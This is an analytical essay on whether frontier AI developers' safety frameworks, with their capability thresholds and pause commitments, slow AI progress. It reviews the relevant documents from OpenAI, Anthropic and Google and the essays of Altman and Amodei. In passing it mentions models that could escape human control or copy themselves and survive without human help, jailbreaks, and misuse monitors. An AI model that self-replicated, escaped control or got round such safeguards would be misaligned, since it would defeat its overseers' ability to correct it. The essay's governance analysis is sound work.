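# Do Safety Frameworks Slow AI Down? Developers' Claims That Safety and Rapid Progress Are Compatible

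## The claim and what it means for a safeguard to bind

A handful of companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind. Their leaders expect great benefits from the technology, but also warn that a sufficiently capable model could help an amateur build a biological weapon, or could escape human control. Many of them add that a company can guard against such dangers without falling behind. The compatibility claim is that strong safeguards and rapid AI progress do not conflict, or that safeguards even make beneficial deployment faster.

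Not everyone in the industry believes that safety and rapid progress are compatible. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reported that industry insiders think the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with safety, and cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that more than $7 trillion will go into scaling AI over the next five years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, does not think anyone can scale AI safely. Akshay Krishnaswamy, chief architect at the software company Palantir, thinks human willpower can find a way to do it. These opinions are hard to check, but the companies can point to something more definite in their written safety frameworks.

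A written safety framework is a document in which an AI developer says which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what safeguards it will then apply. The first ones appeared in late 2023, and all were voluntary. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that California has required large developers to publish and follow a framework since January 2026, that New York has passed a similar act, and that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to write one. The American laws centre on disclosure, so developers still largely choose their own thresholds and safeguards.

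### How an if-then commitment works

Most frameworks are built around if-then commitments, which are promises of the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguard Y in place before going on". As the Carnegie Endowment's primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains, the developer also promises to delay release, or even development, if Y is not ready in time. This is the part that matters most for speed. A promise to stop training or releasing models in that situation is called a pause commitment.

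OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a good example. OpenAI published this version in April 2025 and still called it the foundation of its approach in May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). For biological and chemical weapons, one of the dangers it covers, the "if" is a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which the company must apply stronger safeguards. A model crosses the threshold that OpenAI calls High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the field, and the help must exceed what the tools of 2021 could provide. The "then" is that OpenAI must protect the model against theft to a set standard, and it must have strong safeguards against misuse before it releases the model outside the company.

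To apply the commitment, OpenAI first gives the model automated tests on the stages of making a weapon, from the initial idea through acquiring materials to releasing it. It uses a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because a determined attacker may find a way around refusals. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders, which judges whether the model has crossed the threshold and can ask for deeper studies, such as laboratory trials by outsiders. If the model has crossed it, OpenAI must make a case that its safeguards are good enough. It might show that the model withstands jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules), that monitors catch abusers in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. The panel then makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides, with oversight from a board committee.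 OpenAI keeps the model inside the company until the safeguards are good enough.

At a higher threshold, Critical, the commitment also applies to development. In biology, a model would reach this threshold if it enabled an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI would then have to halt further development until it had worked out what safeguards would be adequate. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, Astra was the first model the company placed at Critical, for its skill in cyberattacks. The same document can therefore delay a product launch in one case and a training run in another, and delaying a training run is a much greater setback for a company that wants to stay ahead.

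Such commitments appeal partly because people who disagree about AI can sign the same one. The Carnegie Endowment paper makes this point about those who expect dangerous capabilities soon and those who expect them late or never. The first group can expect serious safeguards before long, while the second can expect to pay for some testing and not much else. Both could be comfortable while no model was near the thresholds, but that period ended in 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) recounts that several companies could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. Whether the safeguards slowed those releases is a separate question.

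### Four claims that share a name

People who say that safety and progress are compatible may mean any of four things. Evidence for one of these claims is often cited for another that it does not support.

The commercial claim, that a careful company can still succeed in business, is the most modest and is easy to support. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published frameworks by 2024, and Mills reported that two years later both were preparing to go public at multi-trillion-dollar valuations. But success in business is a poor measure of speed. A company might lose three months to safety work and still prosper because its customers are loyal or its rivals lost three months too. It might also prosper because its framework never constrained it.

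A much stronger claim is that safeguards do not slow development at all. Developers seldom say this outright. Anthropic came close in September 2023, when it announced its Responsible Scaling Policy and assured customers that the policy would not alter current uses of Claude or disrupt the availability of its products. That assurance covered products already on the market. In the same announcement, Anthropic accepted that it would have to pause the training of more powerful models if its ability to build them outran its safety work, which would slow development. OpenAI writes that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability. This may well be right, but a safeguard can delay a model's release without reducing its capabilities.

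The trust claim is that safeguards speed up beneficial deployment by earning trust and preventing accidents. Google makes a similar claim when it presents its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) as something that "enables" the company's innovation and deployment. Anthropic compared its policy to the testing that carmakers and aircraft manufacturers do before selling their products, which ultimately benefits customers. Bengio and colleagues independently support the general idea, writing that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and impede adoption. However, they offer this as a general consideration and do not measure how much any particular safeguard has increased adoption.

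The trust claim is about when people get the benefit, which can be long after release. Suppose a hospital would wait a year before using a model it distrusts, but would use a well-tested one straight away. A three-month delay for testing would then bring the benefit forward by nine months. So the trust claim can be true where the no-cost claim is false. The trust claim is also very hard to test, because the evidence for it would mostly be accidents that did not happen.

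The last claim, the deadline claim, is that the threat of a pause pushes a company to finish its safety work on time. Anthropic made this claim explicitly in 2023, when it wrote that the possibility of a pause "directly incentivizes us to solve the necessary safety issues", because solving them is the way to go on scaling. It hoped that other companies would adopt the same standard, in a "race to the top". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic called the commitment to pause or delay perhaps the most notable aspect of its own policy. The Carnegie Endowment paper describes how this would work in an ordinary planning meeting. A company predicts when its models will reach the threshold, works out what must be ready by then, and staffs its teams accordingly.

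### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose that a model is ready for release in week *m*, and that the safeguards its developer has promised are ready in week *s*. A developer that keeps its promise releases the model in whichever week comes later. The delay due to the safeguards is

delay = max(0, *s* − *m*)

that is, *s* − *m* if this is a positive number, and otherwise zero.

Suppose the model is ready in week 20. If the safeguards are ready in week 16, *s* − *m* is −4 and there is no delay. If they are not ready until week 32, the delay is 12 weeks.

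A safeguard is binding if it delays, restricts or stops something the developer would otherwise have done, as it does in the 12-week case. A safeguard is slack if it is in force but changes nothing, because the developer would have met it anyway. Slack safeguards can still be useful. Protection against theft that was ready four weeks early works just as well as protection that held up a launch, and a safeguard that is slack for one model may bind for the next.

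A safeguard can bind without delaying a release. A company can release a model on schedule but block whole classes of questions or limit access to a few selected customers. When access is limited, other customers are still waiting after the official release date, so it makes sense to apply the formula separately to each group of users.

A subtler problem is that *m* itself depends on safety work, which uses engineers and computers that could have gone into the model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model would have been ready in week 17 without safeguard work, but the shared workload pushed it back to week 20. If the safeguards were ready in week 16, the formula gives a delay of zero, even though safety work delayed the model by three weeks. The computing demands, at least, are real and sometimes large. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*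 (2026) reports that monitoring takes up roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it watches. A full accounting would compare the actual release date with the release date without the safeguards. Nobody can observe that second date, so the formula is best understood as a measure of visible waiting and a lower bound on the total delay.

### Why an absence of delay proves little

Suppose a company has had a safety framework for two years and has never held back a model. The lack of delay can have three quite different causes, so it doesn't show that the safeguards impose no burden.

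The company may have finished its safety work early, and there is some evidence that this happens. OpenAI reports that in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, it set out steps to strengthen safeguards, expand testing and add security controls. Its framework commits it to begin such work once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. Google DeepMind (2025) likewise wrote that it applies safeguards before its models reach its thresholds. OpenAI also expects that most releases may need few new safeguards, because it can reuse those it built for earlier ones.

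Alternatively, the company may have set or moved the threshold so that the model did not cross it, in which case there is no *s* to wait for. This need not involve bad faith. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, arguing that it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) and that many of the problems needed solutions at the level of society. That argument is defensible, but the framework can no longer delay a model because of its persuasive abilities, however manipulative it is.

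Even if a threshold doesn't change, somebody has to decide whether a model has crossed it, and OpenAI reserves the right to make a holistic judgement based on all the evidence. The sample threshold in the Carnegie Endowment paper is much more precise. A model crosses it by giving a malicious person with a college education, about $50,000 and six months a better than, say, 10% chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. But no one can run that experiment, so in practice developers use simpler tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry. Judgement therefore seems unavoidable, though it can lean towards caution, as it apparently did in 2025 when companies added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models had crossed a threshold. OpenAI's use of 2021 as a fixed baseline also prevents at least one kind of drift in the threshold. If the comparison were with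 the best tools currently available, each new generation of AI would make the next one look less dangerous.

The remaining possibility is that the company lowered the standard its safeguards had to meet. In the invented example, it could drop the last 12 weeks of work and declare the safeguards ready in week 20. OpenAI has a written provision for something like this. If it can confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its own. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI must announce it, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's. The Carnegie Endowment paper recommends that early voluntary commitments include escape clauses broadly like this one, because careful developers could otherwise lose the race to careless ones. The reasoning is sound enough, but such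 a clause means that a rival's conduct can shorten a delay without anyone having finished the original safety work.

A standard can also weaken without anyone invoking a clause. OpenAI's test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and "sufficiently" can be interpreted in many ways. Bengio and colleagues observe that AI frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical limits on risk that are usual in aviation and nuclear power.

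An outsider will often struggle to tell these causes apart. Bengio and colleagues found few external assessments of whether developers comply with their frameworks, little public information to base them on, and no standardised audits. OpenAI publishes test results and reasoning for its major releases, with redactions it considers necessary. But *m* and *s* are internal dates, and a company has some freedom in how it reports them. It may also be willing to attribute a delay to its own caution when the cause was ordinary engineering problems.

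### Where two of the claims collide

Taken strictly, the no-cost claim is true only if safeguards never bind, meaning that *s* does not exceed *m* for any model. The deadline claim, however, requires that safeguards could bind, because a company hurries its safety work to avoid a wait.

In the invented example, suppose that the safety team would finish in week 32 at its current size and in week 16 with twice the staff. Executives who really expect to hold the model for 12 weeks have a strong reason to hire. Executives who know they will release in week 20 regardless have lost that reason, though they may still hire out of conscience or fear of a lawsuit. Anthropic shows some sign of the first attitude. In a passage that the Carnegie Endowment paper quotes, the company said its security and other safety teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time.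 This is the company's own account, and nobody knows how many people it would have hired without the commitment, but it is what the deadline claim predicts.

The threat of a hold may not be believable if the commitment behind it is voluntary. The Carnegie Endowment paper is sympathetic to if-then commitments but warns that, in the long run, voluntary ones will not stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. A legal duty to follow a published framework, such as California's, should help, at least where the framework's promises are strict. But the prospect of a 12-week hold also gives a company a reason to get rid of the hold, and redrawing the threshold or relaxing the standard may be much easier than finishing the safety work. The pressure that makes the deadline claim plausible therefore also makes it more likely that a company will avoid delay in one of these less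 welcome ways.

The two claims can both be true of the same company if the threat of a delay is real and always prompts enough work to avoid one. The company's record would then show a strict promise, hard work and no delays. But a company with an empty promise would also have no delays. So anyone who cites an unbroken release schedule as proof that safeguards don't slow releases cannot also cite it as proof that the promise to wait has any force.

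An actual hold is much more informative. It refutes the no-cost claim for that model, and it makes the deadline claim more credible by showing that the company will wait. A long series of holds, however, would suggest that the pressure was failing to get the safety work done on time. At least one developer has already reported delays. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that meeting its new security standards had incurred "great cost and delays to frontier research", so the no-cost claim is false in its strict form. We need to look at the individual cases to determine how often and how hard safeguards bind, and whether the other claims survive when they do.

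### What to ask of each case

The first step is to identify what the company or its leader said and which of the four claims it was. The next is to examine the evidence for that claim. A valuation is relevant to the commercial claim, but assessing the no-cost claim requires dates.

What the company held back, and for how long, affects who bore the burden. The company might have held back a training run, a release, or part of a product that only certain customers would have missed. A developer loses revenue and perhaps some of its lead over rivals when a launch is late, but the burden also falls on a biologist whose harmless question a filter refuses, and on patients if a useful medical tool arrives late.

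It also matters whether the written framework caused the hold or managers decided on it separately. When OpenAI explained its delays in August 2026, it wrote that it needed an approach extending beyond its current framework. A hold that managers choose shows that they were willing to wait on that occasion. It is weaker evidence that the framework would have made them wait, and they could choose differently next time.

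## What "Machines of Loving Grace" and "The Intelligence Age" argue

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published the essay *The Intelligence Age* on his personal site in September 2024. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace* a few weeks later. Both men promise enormous benefits from AI and accept that it brings risks.

Longterm Wiki's *Machines of Loving Grace*, a summary page on a reference site, describes Amodei's essay as a widely cited statement of the "responsible scaling" philosophy, a phrase that recalls the name of Anthropic's safety framework. But neither Amodei's essay nor Altman's mentions a written safety framework, a capability threshold or a pause, although their companies had both published frameworks by then.

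### Altman: more computing power, more prosperity

Altman's short essay argues that deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, works and gets predictably better as developers put more resources into it. Developers will therefore keep scaling it up, the essay argues, and better systems will improve people's lives. *The Road to AI Utopia, Paved with (Empty) Splendors*, a hostile commentary by darkfutura, quotes many of the essay's promises, including that everyone will have a personal team of AI experts, that every child will have AI tutors, and that people will eventually fix the climate, found a space colony and discover all of physics. Altman also thought that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might be only "a few thousand days" away (three thousand days is a little over eight years), as Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be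 just 'a few thousand days'*.

Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) highlighted Altman's concession that the Intelligence Age "will not be an entirely positive story". He called the stakes extremely high and urged people to act wisely but with conviction. He argued for pressing on because the upside is so great that people owe it to themselves, and to the future, to work out how to navigate the risks.

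The huge upside is a good reason to try to manage the risks. But it is no reason to think that anyone can do so at the speed Altman expects, and he doesn't say what should happen if they can't. The upside could also justify waiting a couple of years to make sure of it. Waiting would also cause harm, such as patients dying before a cure arrived, and Altman would need to weigh this harm against the risks to show that pressing on is better.

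Altman is more specific about two dangers. The first is upheaval in the labour market, though he expects most jobs to change more slowly than people think. The second is a shortage of AI. Making computing cheap takes a lot of energy and chips, and he warns that without enough infrastructure, people will fight wars over AI and it will become mostly a tool for the rich.

Safety and progress can hardly conflict over the danger of an AI shortage, because both require building more data centres and power stations. The same isn't true of the danger from a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. More computing power would not make that model safer, and might give more people access to it.

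The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noticed the same imbalance in *AI 83 The Mask Comes Off* (2024). He complained that Altman treated AI as a mere tool that would always do what people wanted, and that the essay's main warning was about too little energy and computing power. He also reposted a comparison between Altman's 2015 statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and a 2024 statement about changes to jobs. The comparison is slightly unfair, since a short essay about prosperity need not cover every danger, but the essay contains nothing about how to deal with the threat Altman described in 2015.

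### Amodei: risks as the only obstacle

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei defines what he is predicting much more carefully. By "powerful AI" he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. It would also run as millions of copies, each perhaps 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

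"Machines of Loving Grace" is about the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. Amodei guesses that in this period AI could deliver the advances in biology and medicine that human scientists would otherwise make in 50 to 100 years. He expects cures for most cancers and most mental illnesses, and thinks the human lifespan might double. He is less confident about economic growth in poor countries. He sees no strong reason to believe that AI will help democracy unless people fight for it.

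Near the beginning of "Machines of Loving Grace," Amodei writes that he focuses on risks partly because they are "the only thing standing between us" and a fundamentally positive future. He argues that powerful market forces are already driving the technology forward, and that its development and many of its benefits are more or less inevitable unless the risks derail everything. The risks are much less settled, so he thinks effort can make the most difference there. He also usually writes about risk because he does not want to sound like a propagandist for his own company, a prophet leading people to salvation, or a science fiction enthusiast whom nobody would take seriously.

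"Machines of Loving Grace" describes risks as the only thing between us and a good future. This makes safety necessary for that future, but doesn't address how long safety takes. If making powerful AI safe took two years longer than making it powerful, risks would still be the only obstacle, and the natural advice would be to wait two years.

Amodei gives his reason for speed much later in the essay, and it is geopolitical. He fears that authoritarian governments will use AI for surveillance, propaganda and conquest, so he favours an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies takes the lead by securing its supply chain, scaling quickly, and denying its adversaries chips and chip-making equipment. If he is right, going slowly is dangerous, but safeguards could still slow the democracies down.

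### The limits on speed that Amodei does discuss

Amodei rejects the idea that a superintelligent system would transform the world in days. He asks how much extra intelligence helps with a given task and what else the task needs. Experiments can go only as fast as the cells, animals and machinery they involve. Some fields, such as particle physics, lack data, and some systems are too chaotic to predict. Human laws and habits are also obstacles, as are the laws of physics. AI might find ways around some of these limits over time, but at first they would hold it back.

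Amodei applies this reasoning to biology and guesses that AI could increase the rate of great discoveries, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, at least tenfold. He is very sceptical that it could fit a century of progress into one year, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time even when a genius designs them.

Amodei's discussion of clinical trials is the most relevant part, because trials are a safeguard that clearly slows drug development. Regulators approved the mRNA COVID vaccines in nine months, and he thinks about two would have been enough. He blames bureaucracy for some of the usual delay, but he attributes much of it to drugs that barely work, since researchers need very large studies to detect a small benefit. He expects better drugs to get through faster. If a drug takes about a year from start to finish, and many go through at once, he considers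 the delay "very compatible with radical transformation" over five to ten years.

In the one place where Amodei weighs a safeguard against speed, he accepts that it causes delay and argues that the delay is acceptable. He doesn't apply this approach to AI safeguards, though it would work well there. One could estimate the delay and compare it with the period in which the benefits arrive to judge whether it matters.

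None of the limits in "Machines of Loving Grace" is a safeguard on AI itself. Its timeline starts once powerful AI exists, and the essay describes a world in which everything has gone right. It mentions in passing that if the AI is not aligned (if it doesn't pursue what people want), "we're back to talking about risks". A safety framework applies mostly before that timeline starts, while a company is still deciding whether to train or release the model. The essay uses the word "threshold" only for the level of AI at which the timeline starts.

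### A premise without an argument

Neither man argues for any of the four versions of the compatibility claim. They don't support the commercial claim, because they don't compare how careful and careless companies fare. The market forces Amodei describes push AI forward whether or not its developers are careful. Neither says that safeguards add no time, and neither relies on the threat of a pause, as the deadline claim does.

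Amodei comes closest to the trust claim. He worries that people who distrust AI will refuse its benefits, and he observes that new medicines, though slow to develop, generally do reach patients. He doesn't use this example to argue that regulation builds trust, although patients may accept new drugs partly because regulators have tested them. He expects most individuals to adopt useful technology eventually. He thinks regulation or misplaced fears have greatly reduced the impact of nuclear power, but he doesn't mention the accidents that frightened people.

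Both essays assume that people can deal with AI's risks while the technology advances quickly, and neither explains why dealing with the risks would not slow progress. The argument that written safeguards and speed are compatible appears in Anthropic's and OpenAI's policy documents, not in the essays. Readers could easily attribute it to the essays because Dario Amodei, who wrote in "Machines of Loving Grace" that risks are the only obstacle to a good future, also runs Anthropic, which wrote the Responsible Scaling Policy.

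The evidence in the essays is about what AI will be able to do, and most of it consists of forecasts. Altman has one solid piece of data, the record of AI improving with scale. He also argues by analogy that a lamplighter from the past would find today's prosperity unimaginable, so people today should expect to be just as astonished by the world a hundred years from now.

Amodei offers more data, but his predictions go well beyond it. For instance, he notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. He thinks reductions of 95% or more are possible, which would take nearly 150 years at that rate, but he expects better treatments to speed up the decline. He worked as a biologist, so his judgement deserves some weight, but he concedes that he had no rigorous method for making his list of predictions.

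The forecasts about ability have held up well so far. In 2024 Axios responded to Altman's optimism by noting that AI still made things up, behaved unpredictably and cost a great deal to run. Amodei's definition of powerful AI included the ability to prove unsolved theorems, and in 2026 Platformer reported that an unreleased Anthropic model had made substantial progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis after an employee with no formal mathematical training asked it to. Even if Altman and Amodei are right about everything AI will do, they could still be wrong about whether safety work delays it.

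### The later essays put safety and progress in order

In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, Altman (2025) announced that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building superintelligence. This time he suggested that the best path might be to solve the alignment problem first, so that AI systems reliably pursue what people collectively want in the long run. The next step would be to make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without letting any person, company or country hold too much of it.

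This order puts safety ahead of distribution, but Altman doesn't ask developers to solve alignment before they build superintelligence. Taken strictly, the order wouldn't restrict training, but a company with a superintelligent model and no solution to alignment would have to delay the model's release. Altman doesn't promise to do that, and he gives no test for whether alignment has been solved.

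Critics disagreed about the value of the new passage. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) said the central thesis still seemed to be that AI is all upside. That is too harsh, because Altman writes that people need to solve the safety issues both technically and socially. Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, found much of the essay helpful but thought Altman was trying to persuade readers that everything would be fine, when by default it would not be. This objection is harder to answer, because a plan that begins with "solve the alignment problem" is reassuring only to readers who expect someone to solve it in time.

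Amodei's next long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), is about the dangers he had set aside in 2024. It names the Responsible Scaling Policy and describes how Anthropic applied it. Anthropic's tests in mid-2025 suggested that AI models might already be doubling or tripling a person's chance of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons, so the company released Claude Opus 4 and several later models under stricter protections.

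He also acknowledges that the filters that block answers about biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models, which reduces Anthropic's profits. The company's safety reports on new models often run to hundreds of pages, and he says that effort could have gone into commercial advantage. In a footnote he adds that the company's rules have repeatedly turned out too rigid, because lines that seemed important in advance looked silly later. The essay is stronger evidence that safeguards take money and effort than that they cause delays, since a developer can pay a higher computing bill and still release a model on the same day.

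A bigger change comes near the end, where Amodei writes that taking time to build AI carefully is in "genuine tension" with the need for democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states. In 2024 he wanted democracies to scale quickly and someone to deal with the risks, but he did not ask whether they might have to choose between the two.

Amodei still rejects a general slowdown, calling it "fundamentally untenable" to stop the technology or even slow it substantially. He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company declines to build it, others will do so nearly as fast. If all the companies in democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he sees no way to enforce an agreement with them. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with a single company's promise to pause, because it implies that the pause would gain the world very little time.

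Amodei thinks democracies could slow AI development slightly. They would first deny authoritarian countries the chips and chip-making machines they need, which would hold those countries back by a few years at most. The democracies could then use part of the extra lead to build AI more carefully. To take invented numbers, if they were 24 months ahead and wanted to stay at least 12 months ahead, they could let safeguards delay their models by up to 12 months in total. This order is nearly the reverse of Altman's, since the lead comes first and the extra care afterwards.

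The 24 months are shared by a group of countries, but each company has to decide for itself whether to wait. An American company that waited a year on its own could lose its lead to another American company long before any foreign rival caught up. Amodei recognises this and proposes industry standards and regulation to cover all the companies in democracies. He also warns that companies could save money by removing their filters, and that no single company can solve that problem voluntarily. But his plan depended on chip controls and regulation that Anthropic had advocated and that, by his own account, American policymakers had largely rejected.

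Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, thought the essay more worth reading for its remedies than for its warnings. This seems right for the compatibility claim, because that is where Amodei finally says what would make time for safety. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, called the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier work. It is consistent on authoritarian governments, which already dominated the political part of the 2024 essay, but the 2024 essay did not include his admission that care and speed compete. Amodei returned to the question of slowing down in essays of September and November 2026.

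Altman's tone had also changed by then. In September 2026 he told reporters that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). He also told them that OpenAI had much more capable models coming soon.

### Are the essays marketing?

Many critics suspected that Altman was writing for investors. In *An AI Call to Arms*, Siegler questioned the timing of *The Intelligence Age* and wondered whether it was meant to help close a funding round. About a week after the essay appeared, OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. It was reportedly spending $7 billion a year. *It's Time to Stop Taking Sam Altman at His Word* (2024) concluded that OpenAI's main product was stories. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, also interpreted Altman's essay partly as a message to investors.

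The timing alone doesn't prove much, since Siegler listed several other possible explanations, including the recent launch of OpenAI's o1 model and the possibility that Altman had some free time. The content is stronger evidence. Altman warned the public of war and inequality and proposed a vast expansion of energy and computing as the remedy. Mowshowitz reported that same week that OpenAI was seeking the White House's help to build several data centres of five gigawatts each, which would be part of that expansion.

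Another complaint is that such optimism makes people less cautious. *The Intelligence Age: Sam Altman's Manifesto and Its Oversights*, a commentary in the Mauritius Times, asked why anyone who believed AI was so close to triumph would pause to think. The loss of caution doesn't follow logically, since a person who expects great benefits has more to lose from an accident. But people may still react this way, and Altman's essay contains little to reassure a reader who worries that they will.

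Someone with a stake in AI can still be sincere and correct about it. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, from the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please!, called Altman "hardly a disinterested observer" but still treated *The Gentle Singularity* as a serious attempt to inform as well as persuade. People who believe that AI will bring great prosperity are likely to found AI companies and to write essays about it. In 2024, Amodei gave the risk of sounding like a propagandist as a reason he had written so little about AI's benefits, though acknowledging an incentive doesn't remove it.

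An AI executive gives up nothing by forecasting abundance, and the forecast may help to raise money, so it should carry little weight without separate evidence. In his later essay, Amodei also says things that are less convenient for his company, including that its filters cut into its margins, that AI companies are themselves a danger and deserve close scrutiny, and that governments may need to tax the industry more. These statements are more credible because he has less to gain from them, though even they can make a company that sells itself as the responsible one look good.

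Amodei also mentions that Anthropic's valuation rose more than sixfold in a year when the company was publicly disagreeing with government policy on AI. This is the closest the four essays come to evidence for the commercial claim. But disagreeing publicly with policy is not a safeguard, and investors may have been paying for how well Claude writes code.

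## Anthropic's promise to pause, from 2023 to its withdrawal in 2026

Anthropic (2023) published the argument missing from "Machines of Loving Grace" a year before Amodei's essay appeared, when it announced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy contained both the pause commitment and the deadline claim. Anthropic revised the policy several times, applied its stricter protections to a new model in May 2025, and withdrew the promise to pause in February 2026.

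### Safety levels and the pause

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. A model at Level 1, such as a chess program, poses no meaningful risk of catastrophe (something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage). Level 2 covers models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but would not yet help an attacker much, because the instructions they give are unreliable or no better than a search engine's. Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at this level. A model reaches Level 3 if it substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it passes half of a set of tests of whether it could begin to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic put off defining Level 4.

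Each level came with two sets of protections. Anthropic could not train a Level 3 model until it had the containment measures, which were mainly security against theft. It also could not let anyone use the model, including its own staff, until it had the deployment measures, which protected against misuse. To meet the standard for a launch, the protected model had to withstand dozens of hours of testing on each subject by world-class experts trying to get help with causing a catastrophe.

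A company that wants to stop before a threshold needs to know when it is getting close. Anthropic planned to design its tests to give an early warning, with a sixfold safety buffer measured in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as well as extra computing power. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units, for example, the warning should come at 100. Anthropic promised to test every time effective compute grew fourfold, and at least every three months. In the worst case, a model tested at 99 units would not trigger the warning and would next be tested at 396, well past the warning point but still below the danger point.

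If a test gave a warning and the protections were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and study the model. It might conclude that the test was too conservative, write a new one and resume training. Otherwise it would wait until it had defined the next level and put the containment measures in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, the company would lock down access to it and consider deleting it.

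Anthropic planned for the possibility that safeguards would slow it down. It expected the Level 3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might become relevant within a year or two, and it promised to manage its finances so that it could survive a pause.

### What Anthropic told its customers

The announcement was much more reassuring on this point. In it, Anthropic assured customers about Claude's availability only a few lines after warning that it might have to stop training better models. The full policy shows that the company hoped to keep both promises by letting its partners keep their existing models during a pause.

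This makes the two statements consistent, but only by giving "availability" a narrow meaning. A business that signed up in 2023 was probably paying partly because it expected better models. If Anthropic had paused for a year, Claude 2 would have kept working while rivals' products improved, and some customers would have left.

Even the narrow assurance went further than the policy. Under the policy, if Anthropic discovered that a model on sale was more dangerous than its tests had shown, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check whether existing uses were safe. For Level 3 models, it also planned to keep the ability to restrict access in an extreme emergency. Anthropic thought it would rarely need to withdraw a model, but customers could not have learned from the announcement alone that it might.

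The assurance to customers was accurate when Anthropic gave it, because the company was already taking most of the Level 2 measures and they did not constrain it. The argument to policymakers that a pause would motivate safety work relied on Level 3, where Anthropic expected the safeguards to constrain it and might have to stop.

### The race to the top

In 2023 Anthropic hoped for a race to the top, which would have extended the deadline claim to the whole industry. Every company's wish to be first would have pushed it to solve its safety problems. This version of the idea depends on the pause, because the pause connects safety work to commercial success.

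Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a broader mechanism that works through reputation. Anthropic publishes safety techniques that others can copy, and its risk analyses help the public scrutinise the industry. Most importantly, good practices attract good staff. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. He writes that once a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen customers and the media exert similar pressure.

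This is plausible, since the leading companies compete fiercely for researchers and would want to know why they lost one. But Amodei doesn't name any practice or rival. He is also much better placed to know why people join Anthropic than what other companies do afterwards, and a company may become interested in a practice without adopting it.

Pauses add a further weakness, because recruits can see that a company has published a framework but can't easily see whether the company would follow it to its own disadvantage. Companies are therefore likely to attract recruits more reliably by announcing commitments than by keeping them. The announcements did spread. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that frameworks of this kind became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

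Amodei admits to a tension in the strategy, which is that a company has more influence on others' standards if it leads the field, but its lead also speeds the field up. He does not discuss the problem this reasoning creates for the 2023 promise. Anthropic would lose its lead in a long pause, and with it much of the influence that the race to the top requires. In 2023 the threat of a pause was supposed to drive that race, but by his later reasoning an actual pause would slow it.

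### The revisions before Claude Opus 4

The first major revision came in October 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) restated the commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. Anthropic also published a review of the policy's first year, listing several places where the company had fallen short of its own rules.

One lapse was trivial. Anthropic had finished its latest round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, arguing that rushing makes tests worse. Other lapses mattered more. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step, so they could have underestimated what the model could do. In one subject, Anthropic had relied on rough predictions instead of designing its tests to establish the sixfold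 buffer, because its methods could not predict a model's abilities that precisely.

Anthropic judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk, and given what the models of 2024 could do, it was probably right. But the buffer was supposed to make it safe to let a model grow fourfold between tests. Without a reliable buffer, nobody could be confident that testing would give a warning before a model became dangerous.

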